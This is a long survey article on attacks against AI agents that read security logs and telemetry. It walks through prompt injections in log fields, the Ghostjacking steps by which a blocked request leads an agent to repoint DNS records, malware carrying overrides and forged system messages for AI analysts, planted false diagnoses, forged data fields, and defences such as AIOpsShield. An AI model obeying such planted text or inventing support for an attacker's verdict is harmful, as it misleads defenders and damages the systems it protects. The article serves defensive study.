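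In *The Dark Side of Autonomy*, a talk at Black Hat Asia 2026, Nakajima reports a seemingly opposite result. He studied agents that do forensic work with Velociraptor, a tool that collects evidence from an organisation's machines. His attacker had already broken into a Windows computer and created a scheduled task with planted text in its settings. The text combined two of the classes above. It began with an imitation of the closing brackets of the data format in which the agent receives its results, followed by an instruction, presented as coming from a security administrator, to report that the agent had found no threat.

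Nakajima tested this attack in 800 runs, 50 for each combination of four models and four versions of the analyst's request. When the request set out the steps of the review and an exact format for the answer, the attack never succeeded on three of the models and succeeded in 12% of runs on the fourth. Looser requests raised the success rate on Qwen3-235B from 0% to between 98% and 100%. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate stayed at 34% or less and fell back to 0% with the most casual request, so informality alone doesn't explain the pattern.

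The two studies restricted different things. Pandey and Bhujang used a template that asked only for a verdict. Nakajima's strict request listed signs to look for, such as odd file paths and unusual privileges, and required reasons and indicators along with the verdict. A model has to go back to the evidence to list it, and Pandey and Bhujang recommend making a model cite the fields that support any benign judgement. Nakajima's request also included a sample answer with a verdict of "suspicious" at 85% confidence, which may have pushed the models towards reporting something whatever the log contained. His slides give no false-alarm rate for harmless tasks, so some of the protection may have come from a general tendency to flag tasks as suspicious.

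In another demonstration, Nakajima planted text instructing the agent to accuse a legitimate scheduled task, the one that updates Microsoft's browser. The agent reported the task as malicious and invented reasons for that verdict. An analyst who trusted the report might spend hours investigating the updater, or close the case while the real intruder was still in the system.

### Why success rates range from 16% to 83%

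Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, measured a much higher attack success rate than Pandey and Bhujang did. Their benchmark, LogInject, has 12,847 log entries, and a fifth of them (2,569) contain planted text. The planted text is meant to hide an activity, cause a false alarm, leak information, or take over the model's output. Across three commercially used models without added defences, the attacks succeeded 83.4% of the time on average and 88.2% at most.

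Karanjai and colleagues also split the planted text across several log entries. Each fragment looks harmless to a filter that checks entries one at a time, but a model that reads many entries together can connect them. The attack still worked 76.4% of the time. Pandey and Bhujang could not have observed this effect, because their model handled each log separately.

*The blind sentinel*, from the Emerging Evaluations Project, reports one of the lower success rates. It tests a program that retrieves network logs and has a model summarise them. The attack succeeded in 362 of 2,250 runs (16.1%) across five open models and nine test conditions.

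Part of the gap between 26.6% and 83.4% arises because the studies averaged different things. Without the two weak classes, Pandey and Bhujang's undefended average rises to about 51%. Their attacker also tried only to make a plain attack look harmless, and taking over a model's output in some other way may be easier. The studies also used different models, which could matter more than anything else, as an experiment with the same planted text on eight models shows.

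*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) placed 32 attacks in cloud logs and error reports and gave each model the job of debugging the system, with tools for running commands. Most of the attacks posed as official repair instructions with invented document numbers. The test software intercepted every command before it could run. Llama 3.3 70B issued the planted command word for word in 86.2% of runs, GPT-4o in 52.5%, Claude Opus 4.6 in 8.8%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none of its 160 runs. Changing the model alone can move the rate from 0% to 86%, and in Nakajima's tests changing the analyst's wording alone moved it from 0% to 100%, so a difference of 57 points between two studies that differ in both is not surprising. Because prompt injection has no single success rate, a defender who wants to know the risk has to test the actual model with the actual prompt.

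Llama issued a dangerous command in 44% of runs on Shah's control logs, which described realistic errors but contained no planted instructions. Some of Llama's 86.2% therefore reflects a tendency to carry out repairs mentioned in a log, rather than the skill of the attacks. Recognising an attack also did not always stop a model from following it. Claude Opus 4.6 pointed out the injection in 80% of runs and still issued a dangerous command in 15.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro once identified a suspicious web address in a planted command, removed it, and issued the rest of the command, which changed a setting on a production system.

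All of these experiments used logs that researchers had written or generated. A real pipeline may shorten long fields or rewrite them before a model sees them, which could break an attack or help it. Seymour's *Poisoning the SOC*, a poster from the software company Salesforce at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2026, describes tests of which attacker-controlled fields remain after passing through a company's log system, and whether text in them still steers the agents that read it.

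### What filters miss

One defence is to search incoming text for injections and remove them. Shah tested commercial filters from the large cloud providers on the planted logs. Microsoft's filter flagged only the most blatant of the 32 attacks, and Google's flagged none. Amazon's did not inspect the logs because they reached the agent as tool output, which the filter does not cover. An open-source classifier also caught one attack, but raised a false alarm on a harmless log.

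The same filters detected the attacks when Shah submitted the planted text without the surrounding log. He concludes that timestamps, service names and error codes hide the attacks because developers train the filters on bare injections, not on logs. Developers could train filters on logs, so this weakness might be easier to fix than the underlying problem. Shah reported the bypass to Google, which replied that its bug bounty programme does not cover such bypasses.

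David C warns against relying on filters that look for known phrases, because an attacker can rephrase a sentence in endless ways. Pandey and Bhujang's keyword filter cut the success rate of attacks that used imitated structure against summaries from 75% to 27%, since forged markers are easy to spot. It did not reduce the success of attacks that used false authority against labels, where an ordinary sentence can be enough.

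Karanjai and colleagues got the best result by combining an input filter, a hardened prompt and a check on the output. The combination reduced successful attacks by 90.4% and left 8.4%. (The two figures fit together if the starting point is the highest rate, 88.2%, and not the average.) Whether 8.4% is tolerable depends on what the attacker needs. For an attacker who needs only one success and can send as many requests as they like, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is

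1 − (1 − 0.084)^*n*

which passes one half at eight attempts. Real attempts are not independent, because a wording that fails once will probably fail again, and each attempt also leaves another entry that a person might notice. An attacker who wants to hide a whole intrusion is in a worse position, because a single accurate summary could give it away.

### Ghostjacking: a blocked request that changed the defender's settings

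The models in Pandey and Bhujang's study could only give bad advice. At DEF CON in August 2026, the Israeli start-up Tenet Security presented attacks on agents that could also act. Tenet called the technique Ghostjacking and demonstrated it on widely used services: Cloudflare, which protects and delivers websites; Datadog, which monitors computer systems; and Sentry, which collects error reports from software. In each case, a customer had connected an AI agent to the service through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to access outside data and tools.

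SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* and SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* describe the Cloudflare version, which runs as follows:

1. The attacker sends a website a request that Cloudflare's firewall is certain to block. The browser identification string contains text that looks like the output of a security scanner and reports a fault in the site's domain settings.
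2. The firewall blocks the request and logs the string word for word.
3. An analyst asks an agent to review the blocked requests.
4. The agent reads the false finding and "repairs" the fault by changing the domain records, which tell the internet where to send the site's visitors and email. They now point to the attacker.
5. The agent reports that it has resolved the issue.

The firewall worked as intended, and its log was accurate. The attack requires an agent that can both read that log and change the domain settings, but it doesn't require a break-in.

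Tenet says this worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6. If that means ten attempts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 55% to almost 100%. Even so, that is far higher than in Shah's 160 runs, where the same model never issued a planted command. The tools and the task were different, and so was the effort put into writing the attacks. Shah wrote a fixed set and used it on every model, while Tenet describes a laboratory test in which one AI agent composed attacks on another and learned from each refusal which wording the target would accept. An attacker can rehearse in the same way on a private copy of a commercial agent, and the victim never sees the failed attempts. A low success rate for fixed text is therefore weak evidence that an agent will resist an attacker who adapts.

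In the Datadog version, the attacker submits a false urgent alert using a key that website owners often leave visible in their pages' code. Tenet found more than 2,700 of these keys. Claude Code read the alert, ran the attacker's command and exposed cloud passwords. The Sentry version uses a false error report instead. Sentry's own AI agent can pass this report on to a coding agent, presenting it as its own conclusion.

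Estimates of how many organisations are at risk vary widely. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* (2026) claims that half of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies, are vulnerable. That seems to be based on how many of them use the services (42% use Cloudflare and 48% use Datadog), but a company is vulnerable only if it also has an agent that reads the service's records and has the power to act on them. SC Media reports a more useful figure from Tenet, which found at least 48 organisations with a Cloudflare setup that might be susceptible, six of them in the Fortune 500. Tenet sells protection against hijacked agents, and the coverage doesn't mention anyone independently repeating its tests or any victim of a real Ghostjacking attack.

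Tenet reported the attack to all three companies in June. *Agentjacking at DEF CON 34* (Callahan, 2026) says that Sentry was told on 3 June and by 12 June had installed a filter for one specific string from the attack. Sentry declined to change the platform itself, calling such a fix "technically not defensible". The filter stops the demonstrated attack and probably little else, for the reason David C gives about blocking known phrases. But Sentry's position has some merit, because its service exists to accept error reports from software running on strangers' machines, and it can't know which customers' agents will treat a report as an order. The coverage quotes neither Cloudflare nor Datadog. Tenet says it reported everything, the companies fixed what they could before the talk, and the platforms acknowledge they can't close the underlying gap at their end.

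### Malware that addresses its analyst

Attackers can reach the model through logs or files. Analysts increasingly give suspicious programs to language models, which can explain in seconds what a piece of code does. A program's author can include text in the program meant only for such a model.

Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes an early example, a program its author named Skynet. Someone in the Netherlands uploaded it anonymously to VirusTotal, a public malware-scanning site, in June 2025. The half-finished program collected some files, printed them on the screen and set up an anonymous network connection. It also contained a direct override telling the model to drop its instructions and report that it had found no malware. Check Point gave the code to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and both ignored the planted text and continued the analysis. The override's failure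 agrees with Pandey and Bhujang's results for direct overrides on labels.

A year later, the text had become more elaborate. *macOS.Gaslight* (SentinelLABS, June 2026) analyses Gaslight, a backdoor for Apple computers that steals passwords and browser data and lets its operator run commands on the machine. SentinelLABS, the research arm of a security company, links it to North Korea with high confidence. The program contains 38 forged system messages. They imitate the markers that an automated analysis tool uses to separate its own instructions from the sample, and they report that the session has expired, that memory or disk space has run out, or that operations have failed repeatedly. Most describe a false situation without giving an order. The messages are meant to make the model cut its analysis short or refuse to continue.

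It is unknown whether the planted messages worked on any target. SentinelLABS studied the text but did not report testing it on a model. None of VirusTotal's static scanners detected the file at the time, but that doesn't show whether the messages work, because they target language models. Their effect would also depend on the tool around the model. The malware would go undetected if the tool records an abandoned analysis as "nothing found", but the forged messages would draw attention to the file if the tool passes every abandoned analysis to a person.

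SentinelLABS mentions two more cases. Hades, malicious code spread through software packages, opens with a fake instruction for AI tools. Leaked code from the Shai-Hulud malware contains a string meant to stop Claude Code from analysing it. None of these reports documents a sample that deceived an AI analyst in everyday use, but they show that malware authors expect AI analysts and have started adding text aimed at them.

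### Whether anyone can fix the flaw

David C thinks there is a good chance that developers will never fix prompt injection as thoroughly as they have fixed SQL injection. Researchers build detectors for injections, mark untrusted text and train models to prioritise the developer's instructions. He thinks these defences all try to impose a distinction between data and instructions on a technology that has none. In a classic confused-deputy flaw, an outsider tricks a privileged program into using its privileges for them, and a developer can fix the program. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because he thinks developers can't fix it in the same way. He argues that organisations can only make attacks less likely and less harmful.

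This is a judgement rather than a proof, and some evidence points to real progress. Overrides that the earlier literature treated as strong attacks did not change GPT-4o-mini's labels, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 issued none of Shah's planted commands. But these tests used fixed wordings. Tenet's demonstration suggests that an attacker who keeps rewording the text can still succeed against the same model, and no test of a finite list of attacks could rule this out. No defence in these studies protects against wordings that nobody has thought of yet, as parameterised queries do against SQL injection.

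David C advises buyers to beware of any product that claims to stop prompt injection, and to put fixed limits on what a system can do rather than rely on keeping hostile text out. He writes that a task may not suit a language model if the organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk. He also fears that prompt injection will repeat the history of SQL injection, which researchers described in the 1990s. Those attacks peaked around 2010, and it took a decade of break-ins before safer defaults made them rare.

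## Can false evidence mislead an agent without any instruction?

False evidence is planted content that supports a wrong conclusion but contains no instruction. An attacker who wants the online shop's agent to dismiss an alert could put an instruction in a log field telling the agent to report the activity as harmless. The attacker could instead plant a false statement that last night's errors came from a scheduled backup test. An agent that believes the statement will dismiss the alert, because that would be the right decision if there had been a test.

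Filters for prompt injection look for text that tries to change the agent's task. The sentence about the backup test doesn't do that, and it resembles thousands of true sentences in operations logs. To catch it, a filter would have to check whether the test took place, which is the agent's own job. A developer can train a model not to obey log entries, but can't train it to disbelieve them all, because the agent has to draw its conclusions from them. The false claims of authority in Pandey and Bhujang's tests were close to false evidence, and they worked far better than direct orders.

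False evidence can be a data record instead of a sentence. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) describes a hypothetical coding agent that recommends software libraries based on how often they worked in the past. An attacker reports false failures for secure libraries and false successes for a malicious one, and the agent starts to recommend the malicious one. Each planted record needs only a library's name and a result, so a filter has no wording to inspect. A defender can instead check where the records came from, for example by looking for a single source that supplies 90% of the failures reported for one library.

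### Defenders that cannot take orders

Researchers studied false evidence before language models did security work, using defenders trained by reinforcement learning. These programs try actions in a simulated network, receive rewards for good outcomes, and gradually learn which action suits each situation. *Autonomous Cyber Defense*, from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, describes the hope that such programs will take over some of the work of human defenders, from detecting malicious activity to hardening and recovering systems.

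In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence* (2019), the defender is a program that observes the network as a string of bits, one for each machine and one for each link. This string can't carry a written instruction, so an attacker has to change what the program observes, either during training, so that it learns the wrong response (poisoning), or afterwards, so that it misjudges a situation (evasion).

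Much of the early work let the attacker directly edit what the AI defender observes. In *Network Environment Design for Autonomous Cyberdefense*, Molina-Markham, Miniter and colleagues (2021) thought this unrealistic. The attacker would have to tamper with network traffic and client logs, which defenders can prevent with ordinary measures such as encryption, and an attacker capable of such tampering would be unlikely to start by fooling the AI. They expected attackers to behave in ways that produce misleading observations, and they built a simulator, FARLAND, for training defenders against such behaviour. *Network Defense is Not a Game* (2021), a position paper on the same approach, cautions against using reinforcement learning for network defence without robust protection against attacks on the AI itself.

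Pasquini and colleagues note that this more realistic attacker is still an intruder, for instance one who runs a remote-control program on a machine inside the target. In *Steerability of Autonomous Cyber-Defense Agents by Meta-Attackers*, Burbano, Sasahara and Cardenas (2025) consider an even worse case, in which the attacker has already compromised part of the autonomous defence and tries to steer the rest. They want to help defenders identify the components that most need hardening.

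### How failed requests become a diagnosis

Pasquini and colleagues studied an attacker who has not broken into anything. Their targets were agents for IT operations, which look for the cause of a fault in a computer system and then propose or carry out a repair. The attack goes roughly as follows:

1. The attacker looks over the public site, finds out what software it runs, and chooses a repair that would weaken it, such as going back to a version with a known security flaw.
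2. The attacker writes a short note that gives a false cause for an error and names the harmful repair as the remedy.
3. An automated tool, AIOpsDoom, finds the places where the site accepts input. It sends requests that are bound to fail, with the note in fields such as the username or the page address. Applications tend to log failures in detail because engineers need the detail to find faults, so some of the notes end up in the telemetry.
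4. The failures pile up until they trigger an alert, which activates the agent.
5. The agent searches the telemetry, comes across the note, and presents its cause and remedy as the result of the investigation.
6. Once an operator or another agent has carried out the repair, the attacker exploits the weakened system.

In one run against a simulated social network, AIOpsDoom sent 120 requests and left the note in 29 telemetry entries. The agent first checked network errors and memory use, then found the note in the web server's log. It concluded that outdated server software was causing the errors and recommended installing an upgrade from a software source named by the attacker.

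The agent accepted repair advice from a username field, which had no good reason to contain any. The attacker had caused a large number of real errors and then supplied an explanation for them, so an agent that checked for the errors would have found them. The note also gave the agent the cause and the repair it was looking for. Pasquini and colleagues call this adversarial reward-hacking. Reward hacking is when an AI system satisfies its goal through an unintended shortcut, and here an attacker plants the shortcut.

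The test systems also had no faults of their own, so the only true explanation was that somebody was sending bad requests. Pasquini and colleagues did not test whether an agent would still accept the note if a real fault had left traces in the same logs.

The note includes a recommended action as well as a claimed cause, so it isn't only false evidence. Unlike ordinary prompt injection, it doesn't change the agent's task. The agent keeps looking for a repair, and everything it does seems to serve that purpose.

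### The results, and why some attacks failed

The experiment covered three applications, two ways of building an agent (ReAct and Flash), two OpenAI models, and three harmful repairs. Pasquini and colleagues ran each of the 36 combinations five times, for 180 trials. An attack counted as successful if the agent's final answer matched the attacker's repair. A separate model judged whether they matched, and a manual check of 20 trials found no mistakes.

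The attack succeeded in 90% of trials, though the breakdown of failures lists 20 failed trials, which would make the rate 89%. The table shows how the rate varied.

| What varied | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Application | Social network 97%, online shop 92%, hotel booking 82% |
| Agent design | ReAct 91%, Flash 89% |
| Model | GPT-4o 96%, GPT-4.1 84% |
| Harmful repair | Downgrade to a flawed version 93%, malicious software source 88%, weaker security settings 88% |

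For comparison, Pasquini and colleagues attached the same kind of repair to ten standard prompt injections from public sources, such as an order to ignore all previous instructions. They tested these only on the combination that had been easiest to attack, the social network with a ReAct agent and GPT-4o. None of the attacks worked. The agent recognised the text as malicious and proposed countermeasures in 54% of the runs, and ignored it in 43%.

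The gap between 90% and zero overstates the advantage of false evidence. Several of the ten injections were about novels or tabletop games, while the false diagnosis fitted the errors the agent was investigating. A well-written order that fitted the situation might have done better, as Nakajima's did on some models. Still, the comparison shows that a plausible reason can get an agent to accept a repair that it rejects when it comes with a crude order.

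The attacks failed for three reasons. The hotel application recorded only the addresses of requests, and URL encoding garbled the note so badly that agents often ignored it. The online shop produced a lot of telemetry that no outsider could influence, so the agent sometimes finished without seeing the note. In the remaining failures, the agent recognised the attack. An attacker evidently doesn't need to flood the logs, because the attack on the shop succeeded 92% of the time even though only about 5.5 planted entries per 100 requests got into its telemetry, compared with 75 for the social network.

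GPT-4.1 was more likely than GPT-4o to notice that the entries looked broken and out of place. But even the most resistant combination, GPT-4.1 in a Flash agent, accepted the harmful repair in 82% of trials. The attack also worked on this combination in 11 of 15 tests where the agent was doing a routine inspection and no alert had activated it.

### True details in a false diagnosis

Pasquini and colleagues found that the agents often made the false diagnosis more convincing than the attacker had. In the social network run, the agent looked up the exact version of the web server and included it in its explanation, although the note had not mentioned it. Someone who checked the version number would find it correct and might then trust the rest, even though the agent had no evidence that the software caused the errors.

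A reviewer could ask the agent to cite the records behind each conclusion, but agents do this poorly even when nobody is deceiving them. *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 370 cases reconstructed from reports of real intrusions. On average, the agents retrieved enough evidence for 44.3% of the attack actions that the logs could have revealed, but cited enough for only 25.0%. Because agents often cite too little evidence even without being deceived, insufficient citations are not a reliable sign of deception.

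### AIOpsShield: removing what strangers wrote

Detectors built for prompt injection caught few of the false diagnoses. Pasquini and colleagues ran three of them on every line the agent received. Microsoft's PromptShields and Meta's Prompt-Guard 2 caught none of the false diagnoses, and DataSentinel, a research system, caught 15%. None of the three raised a false alarm on clean telemetry, so their designers could probably make them somewhat more sensitive. But a more sensitive detector would still have to tell a false diagnosis from a true one.

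Pasquini and colleagues therefore built a defence, AIOpsShield, that doesn't judge the text at all. It removes everything an outsider could have written:

1. Before the agent goes into service, the defender runs AIOpsDoom against their own application, with a harmless marker in place of the note.
2. AIOpsShield collects all the logs, metrics and traces and searches them for the marker. Wherever the marker turns up, an outsider can write.
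3. For each type of entry that contains the marker, a language model writes a template that separates the outsider's text from the parts that the application generates. The template has to match five versions of the entry filled with different random characters, and the model tries again until it does. (Data in a strict format doesn't need this step, because a program can derive the template directly.)
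4. Once the agent is running, AIOpsShield intercepts the telemetry on its way to the agent and replaces each piece of outside text with a neutral label, such as "User#12". The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still tell that one username caused fifty errors. The original stays in the logs for human analysts.

The setup produced 84 templates for the social network, 12 for the hotel application and 132 for the online shop. Pasquini and colleagues then repeated their attacks, and none succeeded. To test whether AIOpsShield made the agent less useful, they ran the agent three times on each of twelve tasks involving genuine faults. It succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without AIOpsShield and 17 of 36 with it.

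AIOpsShield depends on a thorough setup. If the marker never reaches some obscure error message, that message will have no template, and an attacker who finds it can still plant a note there. Pasquini and colleagues think this is unlikely because the defender can read the application's source code and the attacker usually can't. Some telemetry may also be too irregular for a template to capture. AIOpsShield does not stop attackers who reach the agent another way, such as by poisoning a different source it reads or adding a malicious tool to the ones it uses.

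An outsider can also mislead an agent without writing any text. The labels hide a visitor's words but leave the number and timing of events unchanged, so an attacker could produce a thousand real failed logins to distract the agent from something else. Pasquini and colleagues did not test this kind of manipulation.

AIOpsShield would probably hide more useful evidence from a security agent than from an operations agent. It was tested on faults such as a wrong port number or a missing database account, which an agent can diagnose without reading anything a visitor wrote. In a security investigation, the visitor's text is often the evidence. For example, a database command in a web address shows that someone is attacking the database, and an agent that sees only a label in its place will miss it. Pasquini and colleagues expect their attack to work on AI-driven SOCs, which process telemetry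 in much the same way as operations agents, but they tested neither the attack nor the defence on them.

### Forged facts

In July 2026, Choi, Kim and colleagues showed in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* that an attacker can forge facts that the system supplies to an agent, such as who sent a message. Such forgeries could mislead even an agent that relies only on these facts and distrusts anything a stranger wrote.

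Suppose an agent retrieves an email. The email service supplies the sender's address, and the sender writes the body. Both reach the model as text, with quotation marks and brackets showing where each part begins and ends. An attacker can write a body that seems to end partway through, followed by what looks like a second email from a trusted colleague. The model may process this as two emails, even though an ordinary program would still find only one.

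Choi and colleagues describe the difference from ordinary prompt injection in a formula. Let *I* be the agent's instructions, *T* the trusted data, *U* the untrusted data, and *A* the attacker's text, which always arrives inside *U*. In ordinary prompt injection, the model behaves almost as if *A* were part of the instructions:

model(*I*, *T*, *U* + *A*) ≈ model(*I* + *A*, *T*, *U*)

In agent data injection, it behaves almost as if *A* were part of the trusted data:

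model(*I*, *T*, *U* + *A*) ≈ model(*I*, *T* + *A*, *U*)

The false diagnoses that AIOpsDoom plants don't fit either formula well. The model could treat such a diagnosis as untrusted log text and still believe it.

Pandey and Bhujang had already found that imitated log structure could corrupt a model's summaries. Choi and colleagues found that the imitation can work even when it is quite inaccurate. Programs often put a backslash before quotation marks in outside text so that other programs don't mistake them for real boundaries. GPT-5.2 accepted forged data with these backslashes in 41.8% of tests, and with dollar signs instead of quotation marks in 38.8%. Including all the expected fields mattered more than using the right punctuation. Across the six models tested, forged records with all the fields succeeded 31% to 43% of the time, and incomplete ones 12% to 20%.

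The researchers demonstrated three attacks on commercial and open-source agents. In one, a product review contained a fake "read more" button with the same identifier as the real "buy now" button, so an agent summarising the reviews bought the product. In another, a stranger's comment on a software project seemed to come from one of its maintainers, and coding agents ran the command in it. In the third, the researchers forged the record of a code review that never took place, and the agent accepted malicious code into the project. Most of these products asked the user for approval first, but gave them either little information or an explanation based on the forged facts.

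None of the tests used security logs, but the same method could plausibly work on them. An outsider could enter a username that a model could misread as a second log record, with its own source address and result. DenyHosts had a similar flaw because it took an address from text the visitor supplied.

### Which defences stop forged facts

Choi and colleagues also tested complete agents running GPT-5.2 in a simulated office with email, files and bank accounts. They used 935 existing prompt injections and 108 new attacks with forged data. The existing injections succeeded in 0.2% of cases with no added defence and in at most 0.7% with any of the defences. The table gives the results for the forged-data attacks.

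| Defence | Success rate of forged data |
|---|---|
| None added | 49.1% |
| Filter that scans incoming text for injections | 50.0% |
| Second model that checks whether each action fits the user's request | 45.4% |
| Plan made before the agent reads outside data | 40.7% |
| Random tags on field names | 28.7% |
| Separate model, without tools, that reads the untrusted data | 25.0% |
| The same, with rules based on where each piece of data came from | 23.1% |
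| Rules on which actions the agent may take | 22.2% |
| Strict tracking of every influence that untrusted data could have | 0% |

The filter caught none of the 108 attacks. The second model let 94 of them through and referred the other 14 to a person, but it gave the right reason in only one case. It was checking whether the agent was still doing what the user had asked, and the agent was still doing so during the attacks. The researchers found a bug in that software that caused some data to lose its label, so the 23.1% may be higher than it needs to be.

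Strict tracking stopped every attack, but agents using it completed only 36.5% of their ordinary tasks, down from 86.5% with no defence. Agents using random tags completed 83.3%. This defence adds an unpredictable code to each genuine field name, so a forged field lacks the right code. It failed mainly when the agent had to process a whole list. For example, an agent adding up bank transactions included a fake one even though its code was wrong. A security agent that counts failed logins could make the same mistake.

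Choi and colleagues also tried stripping quotation marks, brackets and similar characters from outside text. In tests on single questions, this cut the attack success rate from between 31% and 43% to 3% or less. But accuracy on harmless data fell from over 81% to around 70%, because the filter also damaged web addresses and file paths. AIOpsShield removes more text but showed almost no loss in its own tests, which suggests that the loss depends on how much the task needs outside text.

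The gap between 0.2% and 49.1% may overstate how much harder forged facts inherently are to resist, because the ordinary injections came from an established public benchmark and model developers have had time to train against attacks of that kind. Models may get better at resisting forged data now that it has been described. As of July 2026, though, Choi told The Hacker News that his team knew of no released or planned fix. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had confirmed that the attack was valid, and there was no public report of anyone using it outside research.

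### What misleading clues cost newer models

AIOpsDoom fooled the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and the April 2025 version of GPT-4.1, both well behind the models of 2026. Choi and colleagues used leading models from late 2025. *AgentLSD* (Golinelli, Drago and colleagues, September 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5 and five openly available models, including the newer Gemma-4 31B and DeepSeek-V4 Flash. None of these studies covers the strongest commercial models of autumn 2026.

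Golinelli and colleagues gave the agents capture-the-flag challenges, which are puzzles used to teach and test hacking. The agent has to find a weakness in a deliberately flawed website and use it to retrieve a secret string, the flag, which a checking service then checks for correctness. Each challenge had a clean version and versions in which software had added one misleading item, or trap, to the pages. The weakness, the solution and the flag-checking stayed the same. The researchers call this adversarial task contamination, a term that covers both planted instructions and false evidence.

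The eleven challenges were written for the study, so no model could have seen a published solution. In the clean versions, the six models found the flag in 136 of 330 attempts (41%). GPT-5 did best, with 32 of 55. The models rarely solved four of the challenges, and a trap can't reduce a success rate that is already close to zero. The trap results therefore cover only the five challenges that the models solved most often, and only GPT-5 and the three strongest open models.

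The 14 traps belonged to five families. The number of traps in each is in brackets.

| Family | What the trap does | Effect on successes |
|---|---|---|
| Goal hijack (4) | Presents a false target, such as a fake administrator's page, as the next step | Among the largest losses |
| Exploration bait (3) | Points to a tempting file or page that leads nowhere | Among the largest losses |
| False validation (3) | Makes a wrong answer look confirmed | Moderate losses |
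| Time sink (3) | Suggests extra work with no value | Hardly any |
| False authority (1) | Gives a hint an official appearance | Hardly any, but only one trap tested |

The traps affected GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, the most. Goal hijack and exploration bait typically reduced its successes by between half and two thirds compared with runs without traps. The drop was smaller for DeepSeek-V4 Flash, and Gemma-4 31B showed almost none. GPT-5 also succeeded less often, though the researchers tested it on only the five most damaging traps to save money.

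These two families don't test false evidence by itself, because their traps often pair a misleading clue with a suggestion to look at something. False validation comes closer to doing so. DeepSeek solved one challenge in all five clean attempts, but in only two of five when a page contained a false confirmation.

Even when the agents found the flag, the traps slowed them down, typically adding about 20 turns (calls to the model) and 2,000 reasoning tokens. A clean success usually took 10 to 30 turns and 1,000 to 3,000 tokens, so the traps could easily double the effort. In one case, a false confirmation added 39 turns to a challenge that Gemma normally solved in about ten. Gemma still succeeded every time, so counting only correct answers would not have shown the delay.

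Golinelli and colleagues also recorded whether an agent requested any of the fake pages. DeepSeek did so most often, in 57% of its runs with traps, but its success rate was about the same in those runs (87%) as in the rest (85%). Gemma requested a fake page in 39% of runs and succeeded in 70% of those, compared with 92% of the rest. GPT-OSS requested one in 47% of runs and succeeded in 28% of those, compared with 65% of the rest. It spent about 14 steps on the fake pages, while the other two models spent about four. The researchers conclude that robustness depends less on avoiding a trap than on giving up on it quickly. That seems plausible, but an agent that is already stuck may be more likely to request a fake page, so the pages may not have caused all of the difference in success rates.

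Their other explanation, that more capable models resist traps better, fits the results less well. GPT-OSS found 23 flags across all the clean challenges and DeepSeek found 24, yet traps hurt GPT-OSS far more. On the five challenges used for the traps, Gemma had fewer clean successes than DeepSeek but was more robust. An organisation that picks a model by its score on clean tasks may therefore get one that is easy to mislead.

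The sizes of these effects are uncertain because Golinelli and colleagues ran only five attempts for each combination of model, challenge and trap, and did not test for statistical significance. They also had no control with harmless text of the same length. The traps did not adapt to what the agent did, so they were probably weaker than a determined attacker's. On the other hand, nobody warned the agents that the pages might contain deceptions, and a warning might have helped.

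Puzzles also differ from investigations in ways that probably make false evidence look less dangerous. An agent working on a puzzle knows there is a weakness to find, so it has a reason to keep looking after a false lead. Most alerts in a SOC are harmless, so an agent has little reason to doubt a forged note saying that someone has already dealt with the problem. The flag checker rejected every wrong answer at once and let the agent try again, but an agent that closes a real alert because of a forged note may never find out that it was wrong.

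## Do decoys work on AI agents, and what does a touched decoy prove?

Defenders plant false evidence too. The online shop's fake database password is meant to make an intruder believe it opens the database, and trying it sets off an alarm. According to *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026), such alarms work on the premise that legitimate users never touch a fake asset, so any touch is a strong sign of an intruder.

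An ordinary detector has to pick out a few attacks from a mass of similar but harmless activity, and a decoy alarm avoids this problem. The alarm also depends on what a visitor does, so text planted in a log field doesn't affect whether it goes off.

How strongly a touched decoy indicates an intruder depends on how much more often intruders touch decoys than everyone else does. Defenders trust decoys because of their experience with human intruders and human staff. AI agents now attack networks and also do routine work on them, so this experience may no longer apply to either group.

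A decoy can be a whole fake server, known as a honeypot, or a single honeytoken. Vendors often call either kind a "canary" when it has an alarm attached.

### Models that name a trap and attack it anyway

In the white paper *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), Prinos, Brush and Denton of the security vendor Horizon3.ai tested whether language models fall for the bait that defenders set for people. They showed 21 models from ten providers 174 snapshots of what an attacker might see while looking around a system, such as file listings and web traffic. Some lines were harmless, some showed a real weakness and some were bait. Each model marked the lines it would attack and the lines it took for traps. The snapshots came from Honeyquest, an earlier study in which 47 people did the same exercise. The white paper reports 10,962 decisions, which works out to three for each model and snapshot.

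| Where the bait was | Models that took it | People who took it |
|---|---|---|
| File listings | 82% | 42% |
| Web server settings | 87% | 54% |
| Server responses | 84% | 36% |
| Web requests | 70% | 30% |
| Overall | 78.5% | 37% |

Kimi K2 Thinking took the bait least often of the models, but still did so 61% of the time. Recognising a trap made little difference to whether a model attacked it. When a model named a trap in its reasoning, it attacked anyway in 73.4% of cases and avoided the trap in 20%. Claude Opus 4.8 recognised traps in 98% of its reasoning and took 73% of the bait, while Llama 4 Maverick recognised them in 10% and took 68%.

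The white paper's examples make the gap between recognition and action look less clear-cut. Of the three longer quotations from models, only one shows a model attacking the line it suspected. In another, Kimi K2.5 correctly called two lines decoys and then fell for a third. In the last, Claude Opus 4.8 failed to recognise the trap, writing that nothing in the snapshot looked like deliberate bait.

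The models also marked 77.6% of the real weaknesses, compared with 44% for people. A model that marks almost everything as interesting would score high on both real weaknesses and bait. The white paper doesn't give a rate for harmless lines, which would help show whether this happened. *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* (hrbrmstr, 2026) also points out that each model answered a single prompt without tools or memory. Marking a line set off no alarm and drew no response from a defender, so even a model that classified a line as a probable trap had little reason to leave it unmarked.

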